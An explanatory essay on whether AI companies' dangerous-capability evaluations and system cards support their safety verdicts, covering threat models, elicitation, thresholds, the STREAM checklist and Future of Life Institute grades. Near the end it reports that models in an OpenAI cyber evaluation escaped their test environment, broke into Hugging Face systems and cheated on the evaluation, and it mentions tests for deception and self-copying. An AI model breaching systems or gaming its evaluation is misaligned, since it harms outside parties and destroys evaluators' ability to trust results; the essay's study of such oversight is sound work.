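# Do AI Companies' Dangerous-Capability Tests Show What the Companies Say They Show?

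## From a test score to a claim about danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. In some of these tests, the model has to explain why a laboratory culture of a virus has failed to grow. In others, it tries to break into a practice computer network or does the kind of programming task that AI researchers do in their jobs. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually run the tests before they release a new model and publish the results with it in a report called a system card (sometimes a model card or model report). In the card, the company also concludes either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that it may have it and the company has added protections.

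Companies base their verdicts on different amounts of testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard of AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists the biology evaluations in three system cards from that year. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus described more than ten, including a trial with human participants. OpenAI's card for o3 described four. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described three public question sets and open-ended questioning by experts. A larger set of tests can still be worse evidence than a smaller one, depending on what the company infers from the results.

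### How a result decides the safeguards

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for their potential to cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted the tests to measure whether a model is capable of harm on that scale and whether it tends to use its capabilities that way. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Test results would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform decisions about training, release and security.

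A few months later, companies began to write such decisions down in advance in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities would require which safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first version of its framework on September 19, 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, recounts that this version paired levels of capability with required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this type. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a framework calls for stronger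 safeguards.

In practice, the threshold determines when a company must have stronger safeguards. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough from the threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the stronger safeguards were in place. OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, has two thresholds. At "High", the company must have safeguards before release, and at "Critical" it must have them while the model is still in development.

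The link between test results and what a company must do has loosened in places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has a chapter on periodic Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained that Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The tests matter either way, because a company has to know roughly what its model can do before it can apply any rule.

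### The steps between the score and the verdict

A low score on a dangerous-capability test supports a company's claim that a model is safe only if six things are true.

1. Threat model: the company has correctly described who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help.
2. Choice of test: the test measures an ability that matters to one of those steps.
3. Elicitation: the prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts that the testers used brought out the model's full ability.
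4. Real-world ability: the test result is a fair guide to what the model, or a person using it, could do outside the test.
5. Capability threshold: the company has drawn the line between tolerable and dangerous ability in the right place.
6. Likelihood and size of harm: releasing a model that falls below the line leaves the chance and the scale of a disaster acceptably small.

An invented case shows how each of these can go wrong. A company fears that a person with a little training in biology could use its model to produce a dangerous microbe. It writes 200 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory work. Practising biologists average 70 percent, so the company makes that its threshold. The model gets 110 right, or 55 percent. The company announces that the model gives would-be attackers no serious help and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

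The test may assume the wrong threat model. The people most likely to succeed may already be trained and lack help with planning and organisation, which no question in the set covers. Multiple choice may also be a poor format, because a person whose experiment has failed doesn't have four answers to pick from.

Elicitation can cause a larger error than either. Suppose the model refused to answer 40 of the 90 questions it missed, because it had learned in training to decline requests about dangerous biology. It then got 110 of the 160 questions it answered right, or 69 percent. If it would have done equally well on the other 40, refusals account for nearly the whole gap between the model and the biologists. Testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests it would normally refuse, would have revealed this. Allowing a second attempt at each question or access to a search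 engine might have revealed it too.

A test score can overstate or understate the danger a model poses in the real world. Excellent answers may be of little use to a beginner who lacks the manual skill to carry them out, so a high score can overstate the danger. The test can also understate it, because a patient beginner who keeps asking follow-up questions may get a great deal of help from a model whose answers are mediocre.

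The company set the threshold at 70 percent because biologists scored 70 percent, but it has given no reason to think that danger begins at professional competence. Someone who fails nine times in ten may still be dangerous, because one success may be enough. Finally, the company has not considered how many people would try. A slight increase in each person's chance of success matters more if three thousand people intend to try than if three do.

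A score of 55 percent on this quiz gives hardly any reason to believe that the invented model is harmless, although it may be.

Shevlane and colleagues anticipated several of these failures in 2023. They warned that nobody can foresee every route to extreme harm, so threat models can miss some. They also warned that a model can have abilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. They noted that risk also depends on things outside the model, such as other models it may later use as tools and how well society withstands an attack. Finally, they listed overtrust in evaluations as a danger, since reassuring results may lead a developer to release a risky model.

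### Ruling out and ruling in

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability (ruling it out) is harder than showing that the model has it (ruling it in).

One clear success can show that a system has a capability. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index reports that Mythos, an Anthropic system, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. These results are enough to establish that Mythos can find vulnerabilities, without a separate quiz. The likelihood and size of the resulting harm are still uncertain because they depend on who gets access to the system and how fast others repair the software.

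A failure carries much less information. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because the testers prompted it badly, gave it the wrong tools, or set a task that has little to do with the danger. To argue that a model is safe because it is incapable, a company must rule out these other explanations, so all six steps must hold. If the company is 90 percent confident in each step and the steps are independent, its confidence that all six hold should be about 53 percent (0.9⁶). At 95 percent per step, it should be about 74 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the steps are not really independent (a company with a poor threat model will tend to pick poor tests) and some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Still, a company can be fairly confident in each step without having good reason to be confident in the conclusion.

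The argument can still hold if a model scores far from the threshold. Had the invented model answered every question and scored 25 percent, about what guessing among four answers would produce, the testers would have had to make an enormous mistake to miss expert knowledge of biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, makes this point about comparisons between models. Even a large measurement error would matter little far from a threshold, but near one, a small improvement in score could correspond to a real advance towards danger, so developers have to look more closely.

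The Forum describes three ways in which companies rule capabilities out, and each puts its weight on a different step.

The approach that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one. If the company has already judged the older model safe to release without special safeguards, and the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the company infers that the new one is safe too. That conclusion can be no better supported than the judgment about the older model.

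A company can instead look for a bottleneck, a skill that an attacker needs and that is hard to acquire. If experts believe that beginners fail because they lack laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill, the company can conclude that beginners will still fail. One missing ability is enough, provided it is indispensable. The Forum acknowledges several ways this can go wrong. The experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck, so that the model helps in a way nobody tested. A model that fails with today's tools may succeed with later ones. An attacker may combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. A company that uses human expert performance as its threshold also assumes that people well below expert level do not pose a sufficient risk.

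The most direct method is to simulate a large part of the threat. Beginners attempt a harmless version of the core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. The company no longer needs to guess which skill is the bottleneck, but it still has to argue that the simulation resembles the real threat.

There is a wide middle ground between ruling danger out and ruling it in, where a model has passed every test the company can think of but nobody has shown that it could help cause a catastrophe. The Forum advises companies in this position to add safeguards as a precaution or run more demanding tests. A company that does so has decided how to proceed without settling whether the model is dangerous, and it should say so in its system card.

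### "Usually absent"

The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published on July 17, found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. One expert reviewer wrote that even for those three, the "methodology/reasoning explicitly linking a given evaluation or experimental procedure to the risk ..." The institute added that the companies' reports gave little explanation of why they had chosen their evaluations, which risks the evaluations addressed, or how to interpret the results. It advised Anthropic, its highest-scoring company, to include this reasoning in its system cards, and listed the change among improvements that would take relatively modest effort.

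The complaint has since shifted to the first step, the threat model. The 2026 index credits the leading companies with documented evaluation processes tied to their safety frameworks, including tests on helpful-only models, but a panelist found "no discussion of how risks are chosen".

It is easy to read too much into the 2025 remark, as the institute's own report shows. In the body of the report, the remark is a criticism of the companies' lack of transparency about their methods, but in the executive summary, the same words support a claim that the tests themselves fall short of basic standards of risk assessment. Whether a test is good, whether the reasoning from it is sound, and whether the company has published that reasoning are separate questions, and a company can do well on any one of them while failing the others.

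The invented company could run a good test and still reason badly from it. It might replace its quiz with a careful laboratory trial, find that beginners gain nothing from the model, and then declare the model safe in the hands of trained biologists, whom it never tested. It could also reason soundly from its crude quiz, if it concluded only that the new model is worse than its predecessor at answering questions about failed experiments. It might publish an unconvincing forty-page explanation of its 70 percent threshold, or have an excellent argument in an internal memo that no outsider sees.

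Each question also requires its own kind of evidence. Finding out whether a test is good requires experiments, such as comparing quiz scores with what people can do in a laboratory. Judging whether the reasoning is sound requires examining the argument itself. Only the question of publication can be settled by reading the system card, and that is the question the 2025 reviewer answered. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

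Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. Shevlane and colleagues cautioned that published results, test questions and elicitation methods could help people with bad intentions. But the group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also suggested that developers share their risk assessments before release, including the "justification for why the deployment is safe given those results". The Frontier Model Forum likewise wants assessments to offer "clear reasoning about how evidence relates to risk conclusions", though it says only that companies' reports "may include" an explanation of a threshold. A company can explain why it picked a test and where its threshold came from without publishing dangerous test questions. If it omits that explanation, outside readers can't tell whether it has a sound argument that it kept private or no argument at all.

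## What reviews of company reports have found

Outside researchers have checked how much of this explanation companies publish in their system cards. One group wrote a checklist and graded three cards against it. A writer who tracks AI companies examined the support for each of the companies' verdicts. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts award letter grades. All of these reviewers found that companies report scores more readily than they explain them, but the reviewers could not determine whether the companies' verdicts were wrong.

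### A checklist for system cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for what a company should disclose about its tests. The eight authors came mostly from METR, GovAI, Stanford and SecureBio, an organisation that builds and runs biology tests for AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score, but not uplift trials or open-ended probing by experts.

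STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- Threat relevance: which ability and threat model each test bears on, what score would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question.
- Test construction and grading: how many questions there were, in what format, who wrote the answer key and who or what marked the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards switched on, and with what prompts and tools.
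- Model performance: typical and best scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance: how people did on the same test and who those people were, or some other comparison.
- Interpretation of results: the overall conclusion and its link to the evidence, a falsification condition (a result, stated in advance, that would make the company withdraw the conclusion), a forecast, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable internal disagreement.

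A company can earn full, partial or no credit on each criterion. On the criterion of what a score can show, it gets partial credit for stating whether the test could provide strong evidence either way. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges, justify them briefly and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer. A score below 60 percent, which is what science undergraduates get, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be weak evidence that it has the skill, and the company would have to test further. The invented company with the 200-question quiz would fall short on this criterion because it never said why it set its line at 70 percent.

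The standard measures only reporting, so a company could get full marks for describing a useless test in perfect detail. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use it to judge whether a model is safe. A company also gets no credit for information that its system card leaves out, such as expert scores that a test's designers published in their own paper.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

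In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is. But the companies published all three cards before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to satisfy it.

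For most of the tests, two of the authors worked separately. Each went through the criteria, noted the relevant passages in the card, chose a grade and wrote a short reason. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. For lack of time, only one author made the initial assessment of the Gemini card, though all three discussed it afterwards. They sent their judgments to each company's safety team, invited objections, and considered the replies before finalizing the grades. This process should have caught most simple misreadings, but all three authors had helped to write STREAM, and the process could not correct for any view they shared of what deserves credit.

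The paper gives the number of criteria as 28 in one place and 23 in another. Reed and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it matches the alternative questions in the checklist. The checklist has three questions for a test that people marked and three different ones for a test that a model marked. It also has three questions for a company that used a human baseline and two for a company that didn't. If a test has one kind of marker and a human baseline, five of the 28 criteria don't apply, which leaves 23.

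Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one company on at least one test, and eight of those 16 were met fully. No company met the remaining seven even partly. The count of 16 combines the best results from all three companies' cards, and the individual cards did much worse. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on a test about laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risks.

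Of the seven criteria that no company met, Reed and colleagues single out sample questions, full details of elicitation and falsification conditions. The lack of falsification conditions matters most for the link between test and verdict, because if a company never says what result would have led it to call the model dangerous, a reader can't tell whether the test could have changed the verdict. Anthropic published a threshold for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower verdict. According to its framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, but it did not publish them.

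Smaller omissions can also mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed only that it was somewhat better than they were. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to the same chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test, but the expanded chart still gives a very different impression from the original in the model card.

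OpenAI's card had a similar problem. It reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. Someone who read only the card would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. But OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one.

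Anthropic described one of its private tests as 33 questions on biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but gave no sample question. A reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of work, which are very different abilities.

Reed and colleagues say that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They reviewed only benchmarks, which left out Anthropic's trial with human participants, and that trial may be better evidence than any of the company's question sets. They had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed over time, and they asked others to repeat the exercise on newer ones. Nobody seems to have published such a review of the 2026 cards, with STREAM or a similar rubric. The closest thing is a set of principles from SecureBio for its own assessments of models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.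 The principles expand on a standard from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum, but they are rules for how the evaluator works, not a review of what companies publish. Current cards may therefore be better or worse than the spring 2025 counts suggest.

### Verdicts and the reasons for them

A company can complete most of a checklist without giving a convincing reason for its conclusion. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman examined the companies' reasons in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a short review in the newsletter of AI Lab Watch, his project tracking AI companies' safety practices. The review covered the same three companies and largely the same cards. He also accused the companies of weak elicitation, but his main complaint was that the results often looked strong and the companies didn't explain why those results indicated safety.

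OpenAI concluded that its models had not yet reached its "High" threshold for biology, but were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The company reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to tell them apart. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts. These results don't rule out a dangerous ability and, if anything, suggest one. OpenAI may have had a good reason for not rating the models "High". It might have believed, for instance, that beginners fail because they lack hands-on practice, which written advice can't replace. But it didn't make that argument or say what further result would have put o3 over the threshold.

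Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This is the bottleneck argument that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it is a reasonable one. To assess it, readers need to know roughly which stages the company meant and how the model did on them. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended testing but published only the scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. AI Lab Watch points out that the company might have thought the model weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger, and the model card doesn't make clear which. The phrase "consistently or completely" is also a problem, because a model that gets an attacker past a bottleneck half the time does not do so consistently but may still help enough to be dangerous.

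Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together. It said it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities in Opus 4, the larger model, and gave it stronger safeguards. It said Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern for ASL-3 bioweapons-related capabilities" (ASL-3 is the company's name for the stronger tier of protection). Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had decided its conclusion. Stein-Perlman thought two of the thresholds were absurd. Anthropic also noted several times that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but because it had not ruled out dangerous capabilities in Opus 4, Sonnet 4 could be weaker and still be dangerous.

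Anthropic also changed how it used one biology test, LAB-Bench, without explaining why. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company said it considered its version of the test saturated and would no longer use it to rule out capabilities. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the test's threshold and did not mention the earlier statement.

The verdicts on hacking have similar gaps. OpenAI argued that its models were not "able to sufficiently succeed in the professional-level Capture the Flag challenges", which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. Deep Research, an OpenAI system for long research tasks, solved 70 percent of the professional-level challenges without internet access. OpenAI may have had grounds for calling 70 percent insufficient, but it never said what would be sufficient. It also argued that its models could not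 get through realistic practice networks unless the testers gave them the solution code. This reason is more informative because it describes something an attacker would have to do that the models could not.

Anthropic said it relied mainly on two sets of network challenges. On one set, Opus 4 solved the only easy challenge and one of three medium ones, while Sonnet 3.7 had solved none of the four. For the other, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three practice networks. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out catastrophic ability. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gave reasoning that outsiders can examine and dispute, about a different group of challenges in which the model has to exploit flaws in a program. It argued that real systems are more complex, change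 more quickly and resist repeated attempts, so a model that can't reliably solve these exercises is unlikely to help much with real attacks.

Stein-Perlman objected least to Google DeepMind's verdict on hacking. He thought the scores were low enough to suggest safety. The company still hadn't said what its thresholds were.

He reviewed the cards alone, without a rubric, and there is no sign that the companies had a chance to respond. He described his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked. But he quoted the companies' reasons next to their scores, so readers can check most of his objections. He also acknowledged that some of the unexplained choices "might actually be justified, or at least better than the published summary suggests". Reed and colleagues, using a more careful method, likewise found no company that said what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. This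 agreement is some evidence that he read the cards correctly, but it adds little about the industry as a whole because the two reviews cover much the same documents from the same few months.

### Three sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more companies and a longer period. It grades them in six areas, of which risk assessment is the closest to the question here. Reviewers give each company a single letter grade for risk assessment after considering six indicators: dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. These are the risk-assessment grades from the last three editions.

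| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

The gap between the top three companies and the rest appears in every edition and is surely real. Smaller changes in the grades are harder to interpret. In summer 2025, the panel praised Anthropic as the only company to have run an uplift trial with human participants. By winter, Anthropic had not run one for its latest model, which the Future of Life Institute listed as a deterioration, but the company's grade went up. DeepSeek rose from F to D while the institute was still advising it to start publishing system cards and basic test results. The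 winter edition was the first to give reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation, which may have helped DeepSeek, but the summer 2026 edition had a similar briefing and the grade fell back to F.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the letter grades. In summer 2025, the reviewer who found the reasoning from test to risk "usually absent" also had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time". The winter edition came out in December, according to the institute's own press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In that edition, reviewers focused more on the tests themselves. They said companies had not adequately tested external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test. They also thought companies fell short on transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds.

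Reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index found no uplift trial for any of the flagship models and almost no genuinely independent review. On safety frameworks, the institute wrote that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public has little idea what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Reed and colleagues had made a very similar complaint about falsification conditions the year before. The 2026 finding is some evidence that the problem continued after the system cards they studied, although the institute was judging the companies' policies here and not their system cards.

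A change of half a grade means little, partly because the panel is small and changes between editions. It had six members in summer 2025 and eight in winter. By summer 2026, two of those eight had left and one new member had joined, leaving seven. Not every member graded every area, and in winter an area needed only three reviewers to receive a grade. The index also sets no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer may give the most weight to outside testing and another to elicitation.

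The evidence comes mainly from public documents and a questionnaire that companies may decline to answer. Google DeepMind did not return the questionnaire in summer 2025 but did in winter, and its grade rose from C- to C+. The company may have improved its testing, or it may just have told the institute more. None of the six indicators directly measures whether a company's results support its verdict, so a company could move up a grade without explaining its verdict any better.

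The institute that publishes the index also campaigns for regulation of AI. When the winter edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told The American Bazaar that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. The index's information-sharing section records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute chose the indicators and assembled the evidence, but outside experts awarded the grades, and the institute says it picked them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. Its publications are a good source for what companies disclosed and what particular reviewers thought of it, but a weaker basis for claiming that the industry as a whole is getting better or worse.

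There is no winter 2026 edition yet. The Future of Life Institute's website lists the July 2026 edition as the latest, and if the institute keeps to last year's timetable, the next will appear around December.

### Why companies publish less

Companies could reply to these criticisms in several ways, but each reply answers only some of the criticisms. Most of the replies below are inferences by McCaslin, Reed and their colleagues about why companies might withhold information, not explanations from the companies themselves.

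Publishing some details of the tests would help an attacker, as Shevlane and colleagues warned. This is a good reason to withhold questions about a particular pathogen or a record of the model's answers, but a poor reason to omit the number of questions, the experts' scores or the score that would have caused alarm. It also fairly justifies Google DeepMind's vagueness about bottlenecks, since a list of the stages that stop most attackers would be useful to one. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, they consulted people familiar with biology testing at the major companies and changed or dropped criteria that these people considered sensitive. A company can also get credit under STREAM if it blacks out the dangerous parts of a question, as OpenAI did in a 2024 publication, or shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement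 in its card.

Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because the questions may end up in a later model's training data. That model would then score well because it had seen the answers, so companies are right to withhold most of a private test. The risk is much smaller for a single sample question, and Reed and colleagues argue that outsiders would learn a lot from one example, with very little contamination.

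Elicitation details raise a different concern, because a full account of the prompts and tools that got the most out of a model could help people misuse it and might also interest competitors. Reed and colleagues accept this and again suggest that an outside party check the details and vouch for them.

Lack of time explains other gaps. Companies write system cards to commercial deadlines, often with several internal teams and outside evaluators working at once. McCaslin and colleagues say that this pressure makes mistakes more likely. It may well explain why a company forgot to copy the human scores from a published paper. But many of these items take only a few sentences, and a company can prepare a template before the final rush. Time pressure doesn't excuse a missing falsification condition, because a company should write that before it runs the tests.

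Reed and colleagues concede that, while the science is young, a company may reasonably judge risk by weighing a dozen tests, some expert opinion and a good deal of uncertainty together, and that it would have trouble specifying that judgment in advance. They ask instead for a public list of results that would suggest substantially more risk than the company expected. The company could revise the list later and would not have to treat it as binding. It might state, for instance, that a model beating experts on four of six tests would call for a trial with beginners. A company could reasonably object to rigid thresholds, since perhaps no single score would change its mind, but that objection doesn't explain why companies published nothing at all.

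Finally, a company may have reasoned carefully and kept the reasoning private. OpenAI's internal thresholds suggest that some of this goes on, and several companies share details of their tests with government institutes. Private reasoning would disprove any claim that the companies never thought about what their results meant, but outsiders still could not check it, which was Stein-Perlman's complaint. McCaslin and colleagues give a historical reason for wanting to check. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done anything similar with its biology tests.

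McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise that the information it releases will include "our reasoning for the deployment decision". That promise puts OpenAI in a weak position to argue that its reasoning should stay private. For o3, OpenAI published expert-level scores and a verdict of "on the cusp", but not the argument that would connect them.

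## How companies choose which dangers to test for

Before testing, a company has to decide which harms to look for and which tests to use for each. Any harm it leaves out goes untested, but a poor test is harder to notice than an omission because the system card will still have a score under the right heading.

The Frontier Model Forum says a developer should first identify broad areas of risk, then work with specialists on threat scenarios, and then build its tests from those scenarios. A threat scenario is an account of how a harm might come about, based on past events and on what the specialists expect models to be able to do. Early supporters of safety frameworks wanted the same thing. One of them recalls in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* hoping that such policies would "increase efforts to tie capabilities to threat models".

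### Which harms are in scope

Among the twelve frameworks that METR compared, the most common dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, although only six list AI research. Some add large-scale manipulation, models that deceive their developers, or models that copy themselves onto other servers and earn money to keep running. A few cover quite different dangers, such as child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination in Cohere's framework and large-scale discrimination in Nvidia's. The usual short list is therefore a choice that companies should be able to justify.

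Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all appeal to severity, but they add different criteria.

Anthropic limits its framework to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For newly designed chemical and biological weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic also considers how easy a danger is to assess. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, explaining that models are probably strongest there, that the field is "more tractable to assess", and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

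The last reason is the best of the three. Ease of assessment is a sensible way to choose where to start, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model might be in weapons development. Still, Anthropic has named the alternatives and explained why it is leaving them for later, so outsiders can dispute its reasons.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a danger qualifies for full tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI also promises a threat model for each category it tracks, subject to approval by its internal Safety Advisory Group.

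Google DeepMind says it analyses the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need. The rule is clear, but to check how the company applied it, a reader would also need to know which paths it considered and which it set aside.

Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, so an ability that attackers can easily get elsewhere counts for less. It also publishes the scenarios, including one in which small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. That description is much more useful than the label "biological risk" because it identifies the people involved and the obstacle they would have to overcome.

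xAI divides its risks into malicious use and loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, it emphasises biology because the potential harm there is probably greatest and because models may make it much easier for newcomers to cause it.

A reader could not predict the companies' lists from these criteria alone. Google DeepMind has a category for manipulation, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta frameworks that METR surveyed do not. All four companies say they are concerned with severe harm, so they may disagree about how bad manipulation could get, or about whether anyone can measure it. To explain how it applied its criteria, a company would have to list the dangers it considered and say why it rejected some of them.

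### What the companies tested

The Future of Life Institute recorded which tests nine companies reported for their flagship models. Its evidence goes up to June 3, 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
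| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only social engineering, under cyber |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | None reported | Deception | Sycophancy |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not used to assess risk | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
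| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

"None reported" means that the institute found no published test, though the company may have run one privately. The table also omits some other kinds of disclosure. For example, the institute's reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies.

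A "yes" doesn't guarantee that a company used the result to make a decision under its framework. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7's hacking skills, but the institute lists the decision under Anthropic's framework as not applicable. The edition of that framework that METR surveyed in 2025 did include cyber operations.

Two companies with a "yes" in the same column may also test for different dangers. For manipulation, Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.7 could run two influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to deepen political divisions, and concluded that people would still have to direct most of the work. Google DeepMind had people talk with its model and measured how much their beliefs changed, compared with a baseline without AI. xAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model could be bad at running a campaign but very persuasive in conversation, so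 a reassuring result on Anthropic's test would do little to rule out the danger Google DeepMind tested for.

Companies can also miss dangers that combine categories they test separately. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Carter Musheno, an intern at the think tank CSIS, describes the incident in its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment. A company can test how much its model would help a human hacker, and separately test whether the model deceives people, without testing whether a model skilled at hacking will break into a system when that is the easiest way to finish its task.

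### Is the list too short?

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and offer "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The reviewer also called the companies' focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The institute describes a growing number of lawsuits over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm, a risk that none of the five columns in the table covers.

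The complaint about the missing discussion is slightly overstated. Anthropic explained why it began with AI research, and OpenAI said in its card for GPT-5.5 that it prioritizes biology because the potential harm is more severe. But these remarks explain why the companies emphasize some listed dangers over others, and don't compare the listed dangers with those left off.

The complaint about narrowness is more debatable, and the institute itself provides part of the case for a narrow scope. It says it grades companies on dangerous-capability tests because market forces are often enough to deal with routine risks, whereas rare and extreme harms require deliberate foresight. Its priorities for those tests are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improving AI, and misalignment or deception, which is nearly the same list the companies use.

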